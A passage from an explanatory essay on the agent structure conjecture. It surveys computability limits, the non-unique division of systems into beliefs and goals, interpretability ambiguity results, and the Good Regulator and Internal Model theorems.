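Wentworth is not persuaded by disproofs based on Rice's theorem, because neither real agents nor real environments are arbitrary programs. He adds that the theorem applies only when the claim is stated in a rather specific way. The proof supports his reply because it relies on policies that contain an unrelated and possibly endless computation, and evolution and training have no obvious reason to produce such policies. But in his reply he doesn't define a class of programs that includes realistic systems and excludes the ones the proof relies on.

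Restricting policies to finite automata makes questions about their input-output behaviour decidable, but has the drawbacks described earlier. Requiring every program to halt is not enough to make these questions decidable, as the corridor policy shows.

Another option is to make a claim about most programs. For one standard type of Turing machine, whose tape has an end on one side, an algorithm can solve the halting problem for a proportion of machines that approaches 100% as the number of states grows. It works because a random machine usually runs off the end of the tape almost at once. But capable programs are extremely rare among random programs, so this result may not hold for them. A probabilistic version of the conjecture would need a distribution over systems that already perform well.

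Altair's cap on description length also avoids Rice's theorem, though rather trivially. Only finitely many policies have descriptions of at most n symbols, so for any fixed n, an algorithm could identify the good ones by looking them up in a finite list. But no single algorithm can produce the correct list for every n.

### The shortest program

Altair's filter uses the length of a given policy, which anyone can find by counting symbols. But no algorithm can compute, for every policy, the length of the shortest program with the same behaviour. This follows from Rice's theorem, since "some program of at most n symbols behaves like this one" is a nontrivial property of behaviour.

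The same limit applies to single strings. Suppose a program could compute the length of any string's shortest description. We could use it to find and print the first string that has no description shorter than a million symbols. The search program might take only a few thousand symbols, yet it would itself be a description of that string. This contradiction means that no program can compute this length for every string.

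Gregory Chaitin used a similar argument to show that for any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, there is some length L such that the axioms cannot prove of any particular string that its shortest description is longer than L. This matters for attempts to prove that agents are the shortest programs that perform well. Writing down a short agent proves that one exists, but to prove that every alternative is longer, we have to show that no shorter program performs well. Harwood's bound on lookup tables avoids this difficulty because it applies only to programs that store their entries in a particular format.

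### The fastest program

Flint's suggestion that the most computationally efficient program has to separate world modelling from planning assumes that there is a most efficient program. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some functions have none. For any computable amount of speed-up, there is a function that allows at least that much speed-up again and again. If the chosen amount is exponential, then for every program that computes the function there is another whose running time T₂ satisfies

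2^(T₂(x)) < T₁(x)

for all but finitely many inputs x, where T₁ is the running time of the first program. If the first takes 2^100 steps on such an input, the second takes fewer than 100. The second program has a faster rival too, and so on without end.

The theorem holds for any resource that satisfies two axioms, which Fox also uses. The amount used must be defined if and only if the program halts, and an algorithm must be able to check whether that amount equals a given number. Running time and memory both qualify. Blum constructed his functions specially, and nothing suggests that ordinary steering tasks resemble them. But a general theorem would have to exclude such functions or apply to every sufficiently efficient program instead of the most efficient one.

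Even "sufficiently efficient" has to be defined carefully, because constant factors can be enormous. For problems whose solutions are easy to check, Leonid Levin described a method that runs all possible programs in parallel and tests whatever they return. A program of l bits gets about 2^−l of the running time, so the method takes roughly 2^l times as long as that program would take alone. This factor is about 10^301 for a 1,000-bit program, but it doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so the method is as fast as the best program in terms of growth rates. Levin's method is short and contains no world model until it happens to generate one, yet an efficiency theorem that ignores constant factors would have to count it as efficient.

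### The ideal agent as a standard

In Altair's bound, δ is a policy's shortfall from ideal performance, and finding the ideal can be impossible. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* shows that no algorithm can always determine whether there is a plan that succeeds with more than a given probability. The result applies when the agent has infinite or indefinite time and only probabilistic information about the system's state.

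With a fixed number of steps, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Efficient algorithms exist if the agent can see the whole state, but Wentworth wants the theorem to cover environments with hidden state, where the ideal is hard to find. This difficulty makes Altair's bound harder to apply to a real system, but it doesn't make the bound false, since δ has a definite value whether or not anyone can calculate it.

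There may also be no program for the ideal agent. *Recursive rational choice* shows that no algorithm can carry out a perfectly rational choice function when an agent chooses from sets of options drawn from a continuum, represented by approximations in rational numbers. Altair's policies choose between only two actions at each step, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. In a setting where it did apply, no program could get the full score of 1 that his struct function gives only to ideal agents.

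### Finite systems

Every physical computer has finite memory, and a circuit with n input bits has only 2^n possible inputs. Any question about the circuit's outputs is decidable in principle by trying every input, although each extra bit doubles the number of trials.

Faster methods often work, but probably not always. Deciding whether two circuits agree on every input is coNP-complete, so an efficient method that always worked would imply that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even given an exact diagram of a search process, checking whether a larger circuit contains that pattern of gates is also NP-complete if the diagram can be any size. These results concern the worst case, so Wentworth's reply applies here too, and the circuits that training produces may be easier to check.

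Finiteness helps less if a guarantee has to cover systems of every finite size. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues this for certificates of safe behaviour that must hold for highly expressive systems on all finite hardware configurations. The argument uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a universal method of checking, but a mathematician might still prove a particular statement for all finite sizes.

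### Claims about every efficient program

Flint's suggestion amounts to the claim that no program without a separate world model can do certain tasks efficiently. Complexity theorists call this kind of claim a lower bound, and lower bounds are notoriously hard to prove. This comparison is an inference from the form of the claims, not an established result about the agent structure conjecture.

Almost every function of n bits needs a circuit of roughly 2^n/n gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. For 100 bits, this is about 10^28 gates. But nobody has proved that even one function in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to verify, needs more than a small multiple of n gates, or a few hundred for 100 bits.

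Circuit lower bounds are hard to prove partly because small circuits can look random. Many known lower-bound proofs rely on an efficiently testable feature that random functions have and functions with small circuits lack. Razborov and Rudich showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no proof of this type can work for general circuits, because some small circuits compute functions that pass every efficient test for randomness.

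Mathematicians have nevertheless proved that, for one task, every reasonably small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates must contain a particular component, the NOT gate. The circuit receives a list of which people can do which jobs, and determines whether everyone can have a different suitable job. Adding a suitable pair to the list can never change the answer from yes to no, so a circuit made only of AND and OR gates can do the task. But Razborov proved in 1985 that the size of such circuits has to grow faster than any polynomial in the number of people, whereas circuits that also use NOT gates can do the task with polynomial size.

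This proof depends on the severe limits of circuits without NOT gates, and it is easy to check whether a circuit contains one. A similar theorem about world models would need a definition of "world model" under which programs without one are also severely limited. Flint's mixed program has no single stored belief, yet it reaches the same plan as the explicit planner, only more slowly. This suggests that lacking a single stored belief does not limit a program enough for such a theorem.

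## Why one system can be divided into parts in several ways

Two people who can inspect every component of a system and run any experiment on it might still divide it into a world model, a search process and a goal in different ways. They might also disagree about what it believes or what it is trying to achieve.

The freedom to divide a system in different ways creates two problems for the agent structure conjecture. If we can find the three parts in almost anything, including a rock, the conjecture is true but uninformative. If we can find them only in capable systems, but in several incompatible ways, the conjecture may be true and informative, but we can't use it to work out which goal a particular system has.

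### A planner and its opposite

Take a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the behaviour of such a system with a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each state, and the planner is any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Together they explain the thermostat if the planner, given that reward function, returns the thermostat's policy. At least three pairs do this:

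- A perfect planner takes the action with the highest reward. The reward R is 1 for what the thermostat does and 0 for the alternative.
- A perfectly perverse planner takes the action with the lowest reward. The reward is −R, so it is −1 for what the thermostat does and 0 for the alternative.
- A fixed rule turns the heating on in the cold and off in the warm, whatever the rewards are. All the rewards are 0.

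We can construct the same three pairs for any policy, including a person's. Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the policy unchanged in more realistic pairs. A chess program with a reward for winning and a planner that is very good at maximising reward has the same policy as one with a reward for losing and a planner that is equally good at minimising reward.

Choosing the simplest pair doesn't settle the matter. We can recover a policy from any pair that explains it by giving the reward function to the planner, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Conversely, a few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs above. If these two steps together take at most 1,000 bits, no rival explanation can be more than 1,000 bits shorter than any of the three, which is negligible for a policy as complex as a person's. Changing two signs also takes only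 a few bits, so R and −R are always about equally simple. The argument assumes a programming language in which all these steps are short.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person's preferences and biases is more complex than the three artificial pairs. For example, such an account would have to specify how much an irrelevant number shifts the price a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. They present this claim as a conjecture because their evidence is qualitative.

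The result about simplicity is a smaller problem for the agent structure conjecture than for attempts to infer human preferences, because the shortest program for a policy may be a planner with a stored goal. In that case, the "fixed rule" has a short description only because the description includes the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the whole policy but can't look inside the system. Looking inside can rule out the fixed rule. If a program stores a table of numbers, and changing them affects its actions as it would affect a planner's, the program isn't ignoring them. But no experiment can distinguish the perfect planner from the perverse one. Suppose we raise one stored number from 0 to 2, and the program switches to the corresponding action. We may have raised the action's reward in a system that seeks reward, or its penalty in a system that seeks penalties.

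Assuming that a capable system is good at getting what it wants excludes the perverse planner, but not the first pair on the list, which has a perfect planner for every policy, even one that walks into a wall and stays there. Wentworth's premise helps because it concerns far-away outcomes instead of actions, although a reward for being next to a wall would still make that policy look perfect. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them.

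### Beliefs that trade off against utilities

Suppose a system is deciding whether to take an umbrella and gives rain a probability of 0.2. Having the umbrella is worth 6 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry, while going without is worth 0 and 5. The expected utilities are

umbrella: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4
no umbrella: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.

The system takes the umbrella. But other combinations of beliefs and utilities give exactly the same totals:

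| Chance of rain | Utility of umbrella (rain, dry) | Utility of no umbrella (rain, dry) | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6, 4 | 0, 5 | 4.4 and 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.4, 6.4 | 0, 8 | 4.4 and 4 |
| 0.8 | 1.5, 16 | 0, 20 | 4.4 and 4 |

In the top row, the system thinks rain is unlikely but minds getting wet. In the bottom row, it expects rain but hardly cares about it. In general, we can replace the beliefs p with any other beliefs p′ that give every relevant state a positive probability, provided we also replace the utility u(a, s) of action a in state s with

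u′(a, s) = u(a, s) · p(s) / p′(s).

When we calculate the expected utility, p′ cancels out and leaves the original sum.

New evidence doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose the system hears a forecast of rain, which is three times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. In the description that starts with a 0.2 probability of rain, the probability rises to 3/7 and the expected utilities become about 4.86 and 2.86. In the description that starts with 0.5, the probability rises to 0.75 and the expected utilities become 3.4 and 2. The second pair of utilities is 0.7 times the first, so the two descriptions still rank the actions in the same way. This holds for any evidence, as long as both descriptions agree on how likely it is in each state.

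Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives a single set of probabilities from a person's choices, but it assumes that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world. Without this assumption, choices between actions aren't enough to identify the person's real probabilities.

Access to the internals helps in some cases. If a program stores only the products 1.2, 3.2, 0 and 4, its internals give us no reason to prefer one row of the table over another. But if it stores 0.2 separately, uses that number in many different decisions and reports it when asked about rain, we have good reason to prefer the top row. We can also test this by changing the stored number to 0.3. The system should then take the umbrella if its utilities are those in the top row (expected utility 4.6 against 3.5), and leave it if they are those in the middle row (5.6 against 5.2). This test requires a separately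 stored belief, which is part of what a proof of the conjecture is supposed to establish.

### Where the system ends

We usually think of a chess computer as a system that receives moves through a keyboard and shows its replies on a screen. We could also draw the boundary around the processor alone and count the memory chips as part of its environment. The processor reads instructions and data from memory, carries them out, and writes back the results. It follows the same rules whether the computer is playing chess or running a spreadsheet. With this division, the chess position, the search program and the goal are all in the environment, so the system has no agent structure, although nothing physical has changed.

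We can do the same in Altair's formal setting. If the messages between the two machines can be large enough, we can move the policy's memory M into the environment's state, leaving a policy that only applies a fixed function to each message it receives.

One reply is to favour boundaries that little information crosses. Under this rule, the boundary would go around a whole chess computer rather than its processor, because the processor can exchange billions of bytes per second with memory, while a player enters only a few characters per minute. Two people talking would likewise count as separate systems, because far more information flows within each brain than between them. Wentworth's Markov-blanket criterion is a strict rule of this kind. But one boundary with little traffic can lie inside another. A company's accounts department may exchange only a few reports with other departments,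 and the company may exchange only orders and invoices with its customers. Both boundaries are reasonable, but the department and the company may have different goals.

### Whether a rock computes everything

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that any ordinary object implements every finite automaton that receives no input. Suppose an automaton passes through the states A, B, A, B. The atoms in a rock are never in exactly the same arrangement twice, so we can let "A" mean the rock's condition during the first or third minute and "B" its condition during the second or fourth. The rock then also passes through A, B, A, B.

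Putnam extended the argument to automata with inputs and outputs, claiming that any system with a given behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. If this were true, a lookup table that behaved like a planner would implement that planner as much as the planner does, and the agent structure conjecture would add nothing to its premise.

David Chalmers replied to Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). He showed that it is not enough to require that the object would also have made the right transitions from a different starting state. Putnam's rock need not meet this requirement, but any object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings can meet it for every automaton without input. Chalmers's own definition treats the state of a computation as a list of components, each corresponding to a separate part of the object, and requires each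 part to change in the right way for every combination of states of the parts it depends on. A rock is very unlikely to do this for a complex computation. This definition gives the conjecture content again, but it does so by requiring the object to have separate parts.

The post *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* defends a more permissive view. It argues that the same string of bits can represent an integer, a word, a date or a neural network, and that a machine's physical state doesn't determine which. Two tasks reduce to each other if a machine for either one can do the other with little extra effort, and the post proposes that in such cases it makes no sense to ask which task a machine is "really" doing. A commenter objected that exact reductions are rare, giving the example of a video game engine that uses shortcuts to reproduce the typical look of light, and so poorly predicts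 how light behaves in scenes with unusual reflective or translucent materials.

The post's criterion is reasonable for tasks, but we can't use it to answer questions about agent structure, because a planner and its lookup table do the same task and the conjecture is about the difference between them.

### Maps from physical states to beliefs

Martin Biehl, Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues have developed a mathematical account of when we may describe a system as having beliefs and goals. They use an interpretation map, which assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden state of some model world. The map must be consistent, meaning that whenever an observation changes the system's internal state, the assigned beliefs change as Bayes' theorem requires. In *Interpreting Systems as Solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo add goals by also requiring the system's actions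 to be optimal, given the assigned beliefs, for some reward in the model world. They define an agent as a system together with such an interpretation.

This definition excludes many interpretations. Suppose the model world produces a stream of 0s and 1s in which each symbol differs from the previous one with probability 0.1. The system should then give a probability of 0.9 to the next symbol being 1 if the last was 1, and 0.1 if the last was 0. A device whose internal state never changes can't be interpreted as having these beliefs, because one state would have to represent both probabilities.

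A device that remembers only the last symbol has a consistent interpretation in this world, but it also has one for every other probability that the symbols change. The same memory of a 1 represents a 60% belief that the next symbol will also be 1 if the symbols change with probability 0.4, and a 10% belief if they change with probability 0.9.

Now suppose the device also guesses the next symbol, and always guesses that the last one will be repeated. This is optimal if symbols change 10% of the time and the device is rewarded for correct guesses, but also if they change 90% of the time and it is rewarded for wrong ones. The device can therefore count as an agent that expects repetition and wants to be right, or as one that expects change and wants to be wrong.

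*Formalising the Intentional Stance 1*, by Simon McGregor, timorl and Virgo, later showed that every system in a related framework has an interpretation that combines beliefs and desires, though that interpretation may be trivial. Because every system has one, a theorem about capable systems that uses these definitions has to specify a kind of interpretation that most systems lack.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

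Researchers who try to reverse-engineer neural networks face the same ambiguity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual standards of evidence identify a single explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate circuit, meaning a part of the network that can do the task alone.

The first network Méloux and colleagues studied computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms do this. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combines the answers. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. In this network, which had two hidden layers of three units each, they found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They could interpret each circuit's units as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on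 average, which gives 45,543 explanations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for them in the network. They tested for each algorithm with interchange interventions, in which the experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the state from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching their steps to parts of the network.

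As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, but this effect was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. Preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one interpretation either.

These networks do not steer anything, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks trained on richer data might be different. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Their results show that a network can pass the same test for two incompatible algorithms.

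### Maps that fit any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. An alignment map translates a network's internal states into variables that an algorithm might use. If this map can be any reversible function, however complicated, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on every network that does the task. The theorem assumes that:

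- there are at most countably many possible inputs
- every layer preserves all the information about the input
- every output remains reachable from every layer
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network solves the task.

The proof extends Putnam's argument about the rock to cover interventions, and it relies on how freely the map can be chosen. Each internal state identifies the input exactly, so the map can calculate from that state whatever value the algorithm would have at that point. When an experimenter changes this value, the map can translate the change into an internal state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts.

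Researchers have found such maps in experiments, even for networks that can't do the task. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name the recipient, Juana. The candidate algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm passed 100% of the interchange tests even on untrained models with random weights. With linear maps, it came close to perfect only on the fully trained model with 410 million parameters, which could do the task.

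The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but the map may not be learnable from limited data or work on new inputs. In another task, one of three algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy with every type of map, probably because even the nonlinear maps were too small. Even so, if a definition of agent structure allows any translation of a system's states, a network with random weights could count as containing a world model and a search process.

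### What happens in larger trained networks

Language models have this ambiguity too. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied questions that need two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons that shifted the model towards the intermediate answer (here, Simba) when he copied in their values from the first-step question. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Copying the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases across three models. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. He identified these pairs from the models' scores and didn't check the text the models would generate.

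*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. It proves that, if the contributions of the connections are approximately additive, a task can have several circuits that share few connections and all reproduce the model's behaviour. Suppose 40 connections each contribute to a total score between 0 and 100. There are about 10^12 subsets of these connections, but the range contains only 10,000 intervals of width 0.01. Each interval therefore contains about 100 million subsets on average, so many subsets give almost the same score.

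Different circuits can implement the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of common or rare words. The circuits looked specialised, but a circuit found with rare words also worked on common ones. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same method detected a difference in small networks that used two separate rules. The tests could have missed very small differences, and they didn't look for specialisation inside individual components.

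Two descriptions of one mechanism are a different problem from two mechanisms with the same behaviour. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two networks, one with feedback and one without, that give the same outputs with the same probabilities at a chosen delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart, but a recording from one interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. More access doesn't help with the planner and its opposite, because those are two descriptions of one mechanism and predict the same result for every experiment.

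He and colleagues also show that some structural claims hold even when the parts aren't unique. They define a network's circuit size as the smallest number of components that carry a given variable well enough. To show that this number is at most three, an experimenter needs to find only one suitable set of three components. They established 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models. Researchers could likewise try to prove that an agent has at least one suitable world model, without having to prove that it has only one.

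### Restricting the map

The most direct way to prevent trivial results is to allow only simple maps from a class fixed in advance, such as linear maps or maps with a short description. The theorem would then be that every policy that performs well enough has a map in this class onto a planner with a world model and a goal, and that few incompetent policies do. Without the second part, about incompetent policies, the theorem might be true only because the class of maps is too broad.

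The results on random Pythia models suggest that linear maps are a promising choice. But a theorem restricted to them assumes that capable systems encode their beliefs and goals linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts in other ways. Any capable system with a nonlinear world model would be a counterexample. If we allow more complicated maps to include such systems, we have no principled limit on how complicated the maps can be.

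Linearity also doesn't remove the ambiguities about goals and beliefs. Multiplying a reward by −1 and rescaling the utilities in the umbrella example by p/p′ are both linear operations.

### Uniqueness up to an equivalence

Some theorems identify an object except for differences that don't matter. For example, the theorem on minimal automata identifies an automaton except for the names of its states. Similarly, expected-utility theory identifies the utility function that represents someone's preferences between gambles, except that adding a constant to it or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the preferences the same. These are the only changes that do so.

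If a similar theorem held for agents, any two divisions that fit the same capable policy would be related by one of a listed set of transformations. The interchangeable circuits of Makou and colleagues are encouraging evidence for such a theorem, although they concern copying rather than planning. The thousands of explanations of the XOR network are evidence against it, because some describe different algorithms.

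The value of such a theorem depends on which transformations are on the list. If the list includes replacing R and its planner with their opposites, we could not use the theorem to determine whether the system wants to cause an outcome or prevent it. Leaving this transformation off the list requires an assumption that excludes perverse planners. In the umbrella example, a theorem might show that the products of probability and utility are unique. We could then predict the system's choices between the actions considered, but not what it would do if someone corrected its beliefs.

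Real systems will also fit a description only approximately. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticises the usual standard, causal abstraction, for testing only whether a system matches an algorithm under interventions and not how closely, which makes partial explanations hard to compare. A theorem for approximate agents would need to establish how different two divisions can be when both fit almost perfectly.

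### Agency relative to an interpretation

We could also accept that there is no single correct division. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined the intentional stance as predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises his view that no observer-independent fact determines whether a system is an agent, but that how well the intentional stance predicts the system for a given observer is objective. On this view, superintelligent Martians who could predict our every move from physics might not need to treat us as agents. Charlie Steiner added in the discussion that even one person may fit several such descriptions, depending on the environment and the observer's purpose.

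On this view, the claim to prove is that for any policy that performs well enough, an observer with limited computing power can predict its actions better by assigning it beliefs and goals than by using any other description of similar length. This is probably easier to prove than a claim about internal parts, but the conclusion is also much closer to the premise. If a policy reliably wins at chess, "it wants to win" is a good short predictor almost by definition, even if the policy is a lookup table.

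Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection to jbkjr's post. Arguments about AI risk depend on what a system will do in situations nobody has observed. The intentional stance may have worked so far, but this doesn't explain why it should keep working in new situations. jbkjr replied that we could require the predictions to hold in new situations, and that a description which does this well should mirror the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible. Shah agreed. But requiring the description to mirror the causes brings back the original question of what is inside the system, and a theorem would again need a rule for matching parts of the description to parts of the mechanism.

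## Why exact theorems do not cover nearly optimal systems

Cybernetics and control theory have several theorems that a good controller must be, or contain, a model of what it controls. These are the closest earlier results to the agent structure conjecture. But each assumes that the controller is exactly optimal or has exactly zero error, and no person, animal or trained network performs that well.

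### The Good Regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that sees the state S of some system and responds with an action R. The state and action together determine an outcome Z = ψ(R, S). The regulator is optimal if the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Low entropy means the outcomes are consistent, but not necessarily desirable. For example, a thermostat that almost always brings the room to 350°F would do very well by this measure, as Alfred Harwood points out in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024).

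By the theorem, R is a function of S in the simplest optimal regulator, so the regulator never acts at random. To prove it, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes causes outcome z₁ and sometimes z₃, and that z₁ is more common overall. The regulator could always cause z₁ in that state instead. This would lower the entropy, because shifting probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always does, so the regulator wasn't optimal. In Harwood's example, a regulator tosses a coin in one of three equally likely states and gets z₁ five-sixths of the time, with an entropy of 0.65 bits. If it always causes z₁ in that state instead, the entropy falls to 0. An optimal regulator could still choose at random between actions with the same outcome, but the word "simplest" excludes this.

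For Conant and Ashby, a "model" is just an action that depends on the system's state in a fixed way. A regulator that always does the same thing counts as a model, because a constant is still a function of the state. They acknowledge that equally successful but more complicated regulators need not be models.

The proof needs exact optimality because the only contradiction it derives is that the entropy could be lower. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states, and the regulator tosses a fair coin between a right and a wrong action in 10 of them. If every wrong action has the same bad outcome, that outcome occurs 0.5% of the time and the entropy is about 0.045 bits instead of 0. The regulator is close to optimal even though its action is completely random in those 10 states.

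Wentworth repaired some of these weaknesses in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His regulator sees data X instead of the state S, and maximises expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then acts the same way on any two observations that lead to the same posterior distribution over S. Harwood proved a similar result for entropy in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

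Harwood stresses that all these results concern behaviour. The regulator acts as if it calculated the posterior and then discarded the data, but it might use a lookup table that maps data directly to actions.

### The Gooder Regulator theorem

Wentworth's post goes on to prove a stronger result, now known as the Gooder Regulator theorem, which does concern internals. The regulator receives data in two rounds. After the first round, X, it stores something about the data in a memory M and loses access to the rest. The second round, Y, determines which decision problem, or "game", it faces, and it then acts using only M and Y. Wentworth makes four assumptions:

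- The regulator maximises expected utility exactly.
- It must carry information from the first round to the second.
- M contains as little information as optimal play allows.
- The set of games is rich, meaning that for any two different posteriors, at least one game has different optimal actions.

Under these assumptions, M is equivalent to the posterior over S given X, up to a choice of encoding. M has to distinguish two observations that lead to different posteriors, because some game requires different actions for them. If the posteriors are the same, M must treat the observations as identical, since distinguishing them would mean carrying information it doesn't need.

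For example, suppose a regulator sees weather data and works out a probability p of rain. It can then buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. The ticket's price is random, between £0 and £1, and the best strategy is to buy whenever the price is below p. This set of games is rich, because at any price between two different values of p, the regulator should buy if p is the higher value but not if it is the lower. The theorem therefore implies that M must store p exactly, which takes infinitely many bits if p can take any value from 0 to 1.

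A regulator that rounds p to the nearest tenth needs to store only one of 11 values, which takes less than 3.5 bits. When its rounded value is q, it loses an average of (p − q)²/2 pounds per offer, because it makes mistakes only at prices between p and q, where each mistake loses little. If all values of p are equally likely, it earns 99.75% of the maximum profit. Each stored value merges infinitely many posteriors, so the regulator's memory is not equivalent to the posterior.

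The assumption of minimal information fails just as easily. A regulator that also remembers the day of the week, when this is irrelevant to its task, can perform equally well, but its memory will differ between observations that lead to the same posterior. There is no obvious reason why trained networks or brains would discard all irrelevant information.

In the discussion under *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Q Home asked why this theorem doesn't solve the whole problem. One reason is that it requires exactly optimal play. It also assumes a bottleneck with a memory inside it, whereas a proof of Wentworth's version of the conjecture has to establish that such a part exists. The theorem doesn't restrict how the regulator gets from M and Y to an action, so the regulator could look up the answer. The utility function is part of the problem setup and need not be stored anywhere.

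### The Internal Model Principle

The regulators in these theorems act on information about the system and never observe the outcome. A commenter on Harwood's generalisation objected that the theorem does not cover ordinary thermostats, which react to the temperature they control. The Internal Model Principle covers controllers that react to errors. Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham developed it for linear systems in the 1970s, and Wonham's *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018) restates it using only sets and functions.

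The simplest case is a heater in cold weather. Suppose that an unheated room would settle 10 degrees below the target, and that the heater adds k degrees of warmth for every degree by which the room is too cold. The room then settles at an error e that satisfies

e = 10 − ke, so e = 10/(1 + k).

The error never reaches zero, because with no error the heater would switch off. Adding a fixed 10 degrees of warmth to the heater's output would remove the error, but only in that weather. The heater can reach the target at any outside temperature if it sets its output from a running total of its past errors. The total grows until the error is zero and then stays constant for as long as the weather does. Engineers call the part that keeps this total an integrator, and it is an internal model of a constant disturbance.

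Wonham's general version combines the controller and its surroundings into one system whose state is x. A function α moves the system one step forward, and a function γ extracts the controller's state from x. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The system eventually settles into a set of states that it never leaves.
- All these settled states are good ones, in which the error is exactly zero.
- While the error is zero, the controller receives no signal from outside, so its next state depends only on its current state.
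- Any two settled states eventually lead to different sequences of controller states.

If two settled states had the same controller state, then by the third assumption the controller would behave identically from then on in both cases, which contradicts the fourth. Every settled state therefore has its own controller state. There is also a rule α_C for updating the controller alone that satisfies α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every settled state x. The controller's states thus mirror the states of the world step by step, and this correspondence is the "model" in the theorem. A second version of the principle assumes that regulation stays perfect when the system's parameters vary, and derives both the feedback and the model.

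A reader of Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle* (2025) thought the theorem more or less assumes its conclusion. Harwood broadly agreed, but added that for Wonham the interesting claim is that working controllers satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

Real controllers satisfy the conditions of exact theorems only approximately. In *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* (2025), Harwood notes that the error in many control systems becomes small but never reaches zero. The controller then keeps receiving an error signal, so its next state depends on the outside world as well as on its own current state, and the proof of the principle fails. We could round small errors down to zero, but Harwood doubts that this works for every system. For example, if an error starts at one billionth of the system's range and doubles at every step, it exceeds that range after 30 steps.

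The heater's error is 1 degree with k = 9 and 0.01 degrees with k = 999, although it has no memory in either case. Wonham notes that feedback alone can reduce the error this way, but only by reacting very strongly to small deviations. An integrator is therefore required only when the tolerance is exactly zero, because for any larger tolerance some heater without one is good enough.

Limiting the strength of the reaction would restore part of the conclusion. If k can't exceed 9, a heater that settles within half a degree of the target in all weather must have more than a proportional response. Such a limit is realistic, since strong reactions amplify measurement noise and can make a system oscillate.

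The principle does concern the controller's internal states, but the model it guarantees can be a mere correlation. Two accurate clocks in different towns satisfy it, although moving the hands of one has no effect on the other. Harwood also retells an example by Imran Thobani, in which high and low waves alternate every hour and the first wave either throws a radioactive rock up the beach or drags it out to sea. The rock's location shows which kind of wave came first, and its decaying radioactivity shows how many hours have passed. Together they reveal the current wave, so the rock "models" the sea without controlling anything. Even for real controllers, the model covers only the good states, not the bad ones an agent would have to steer away from.

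*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having a model of its environment. This includes the many systems from artificial-life research that perform tasks with no apparent model. But the model is part of the observer's description, so the result doesn't establish that the system contains a separate part that does the modelling.

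### Average loss and worst-case loss

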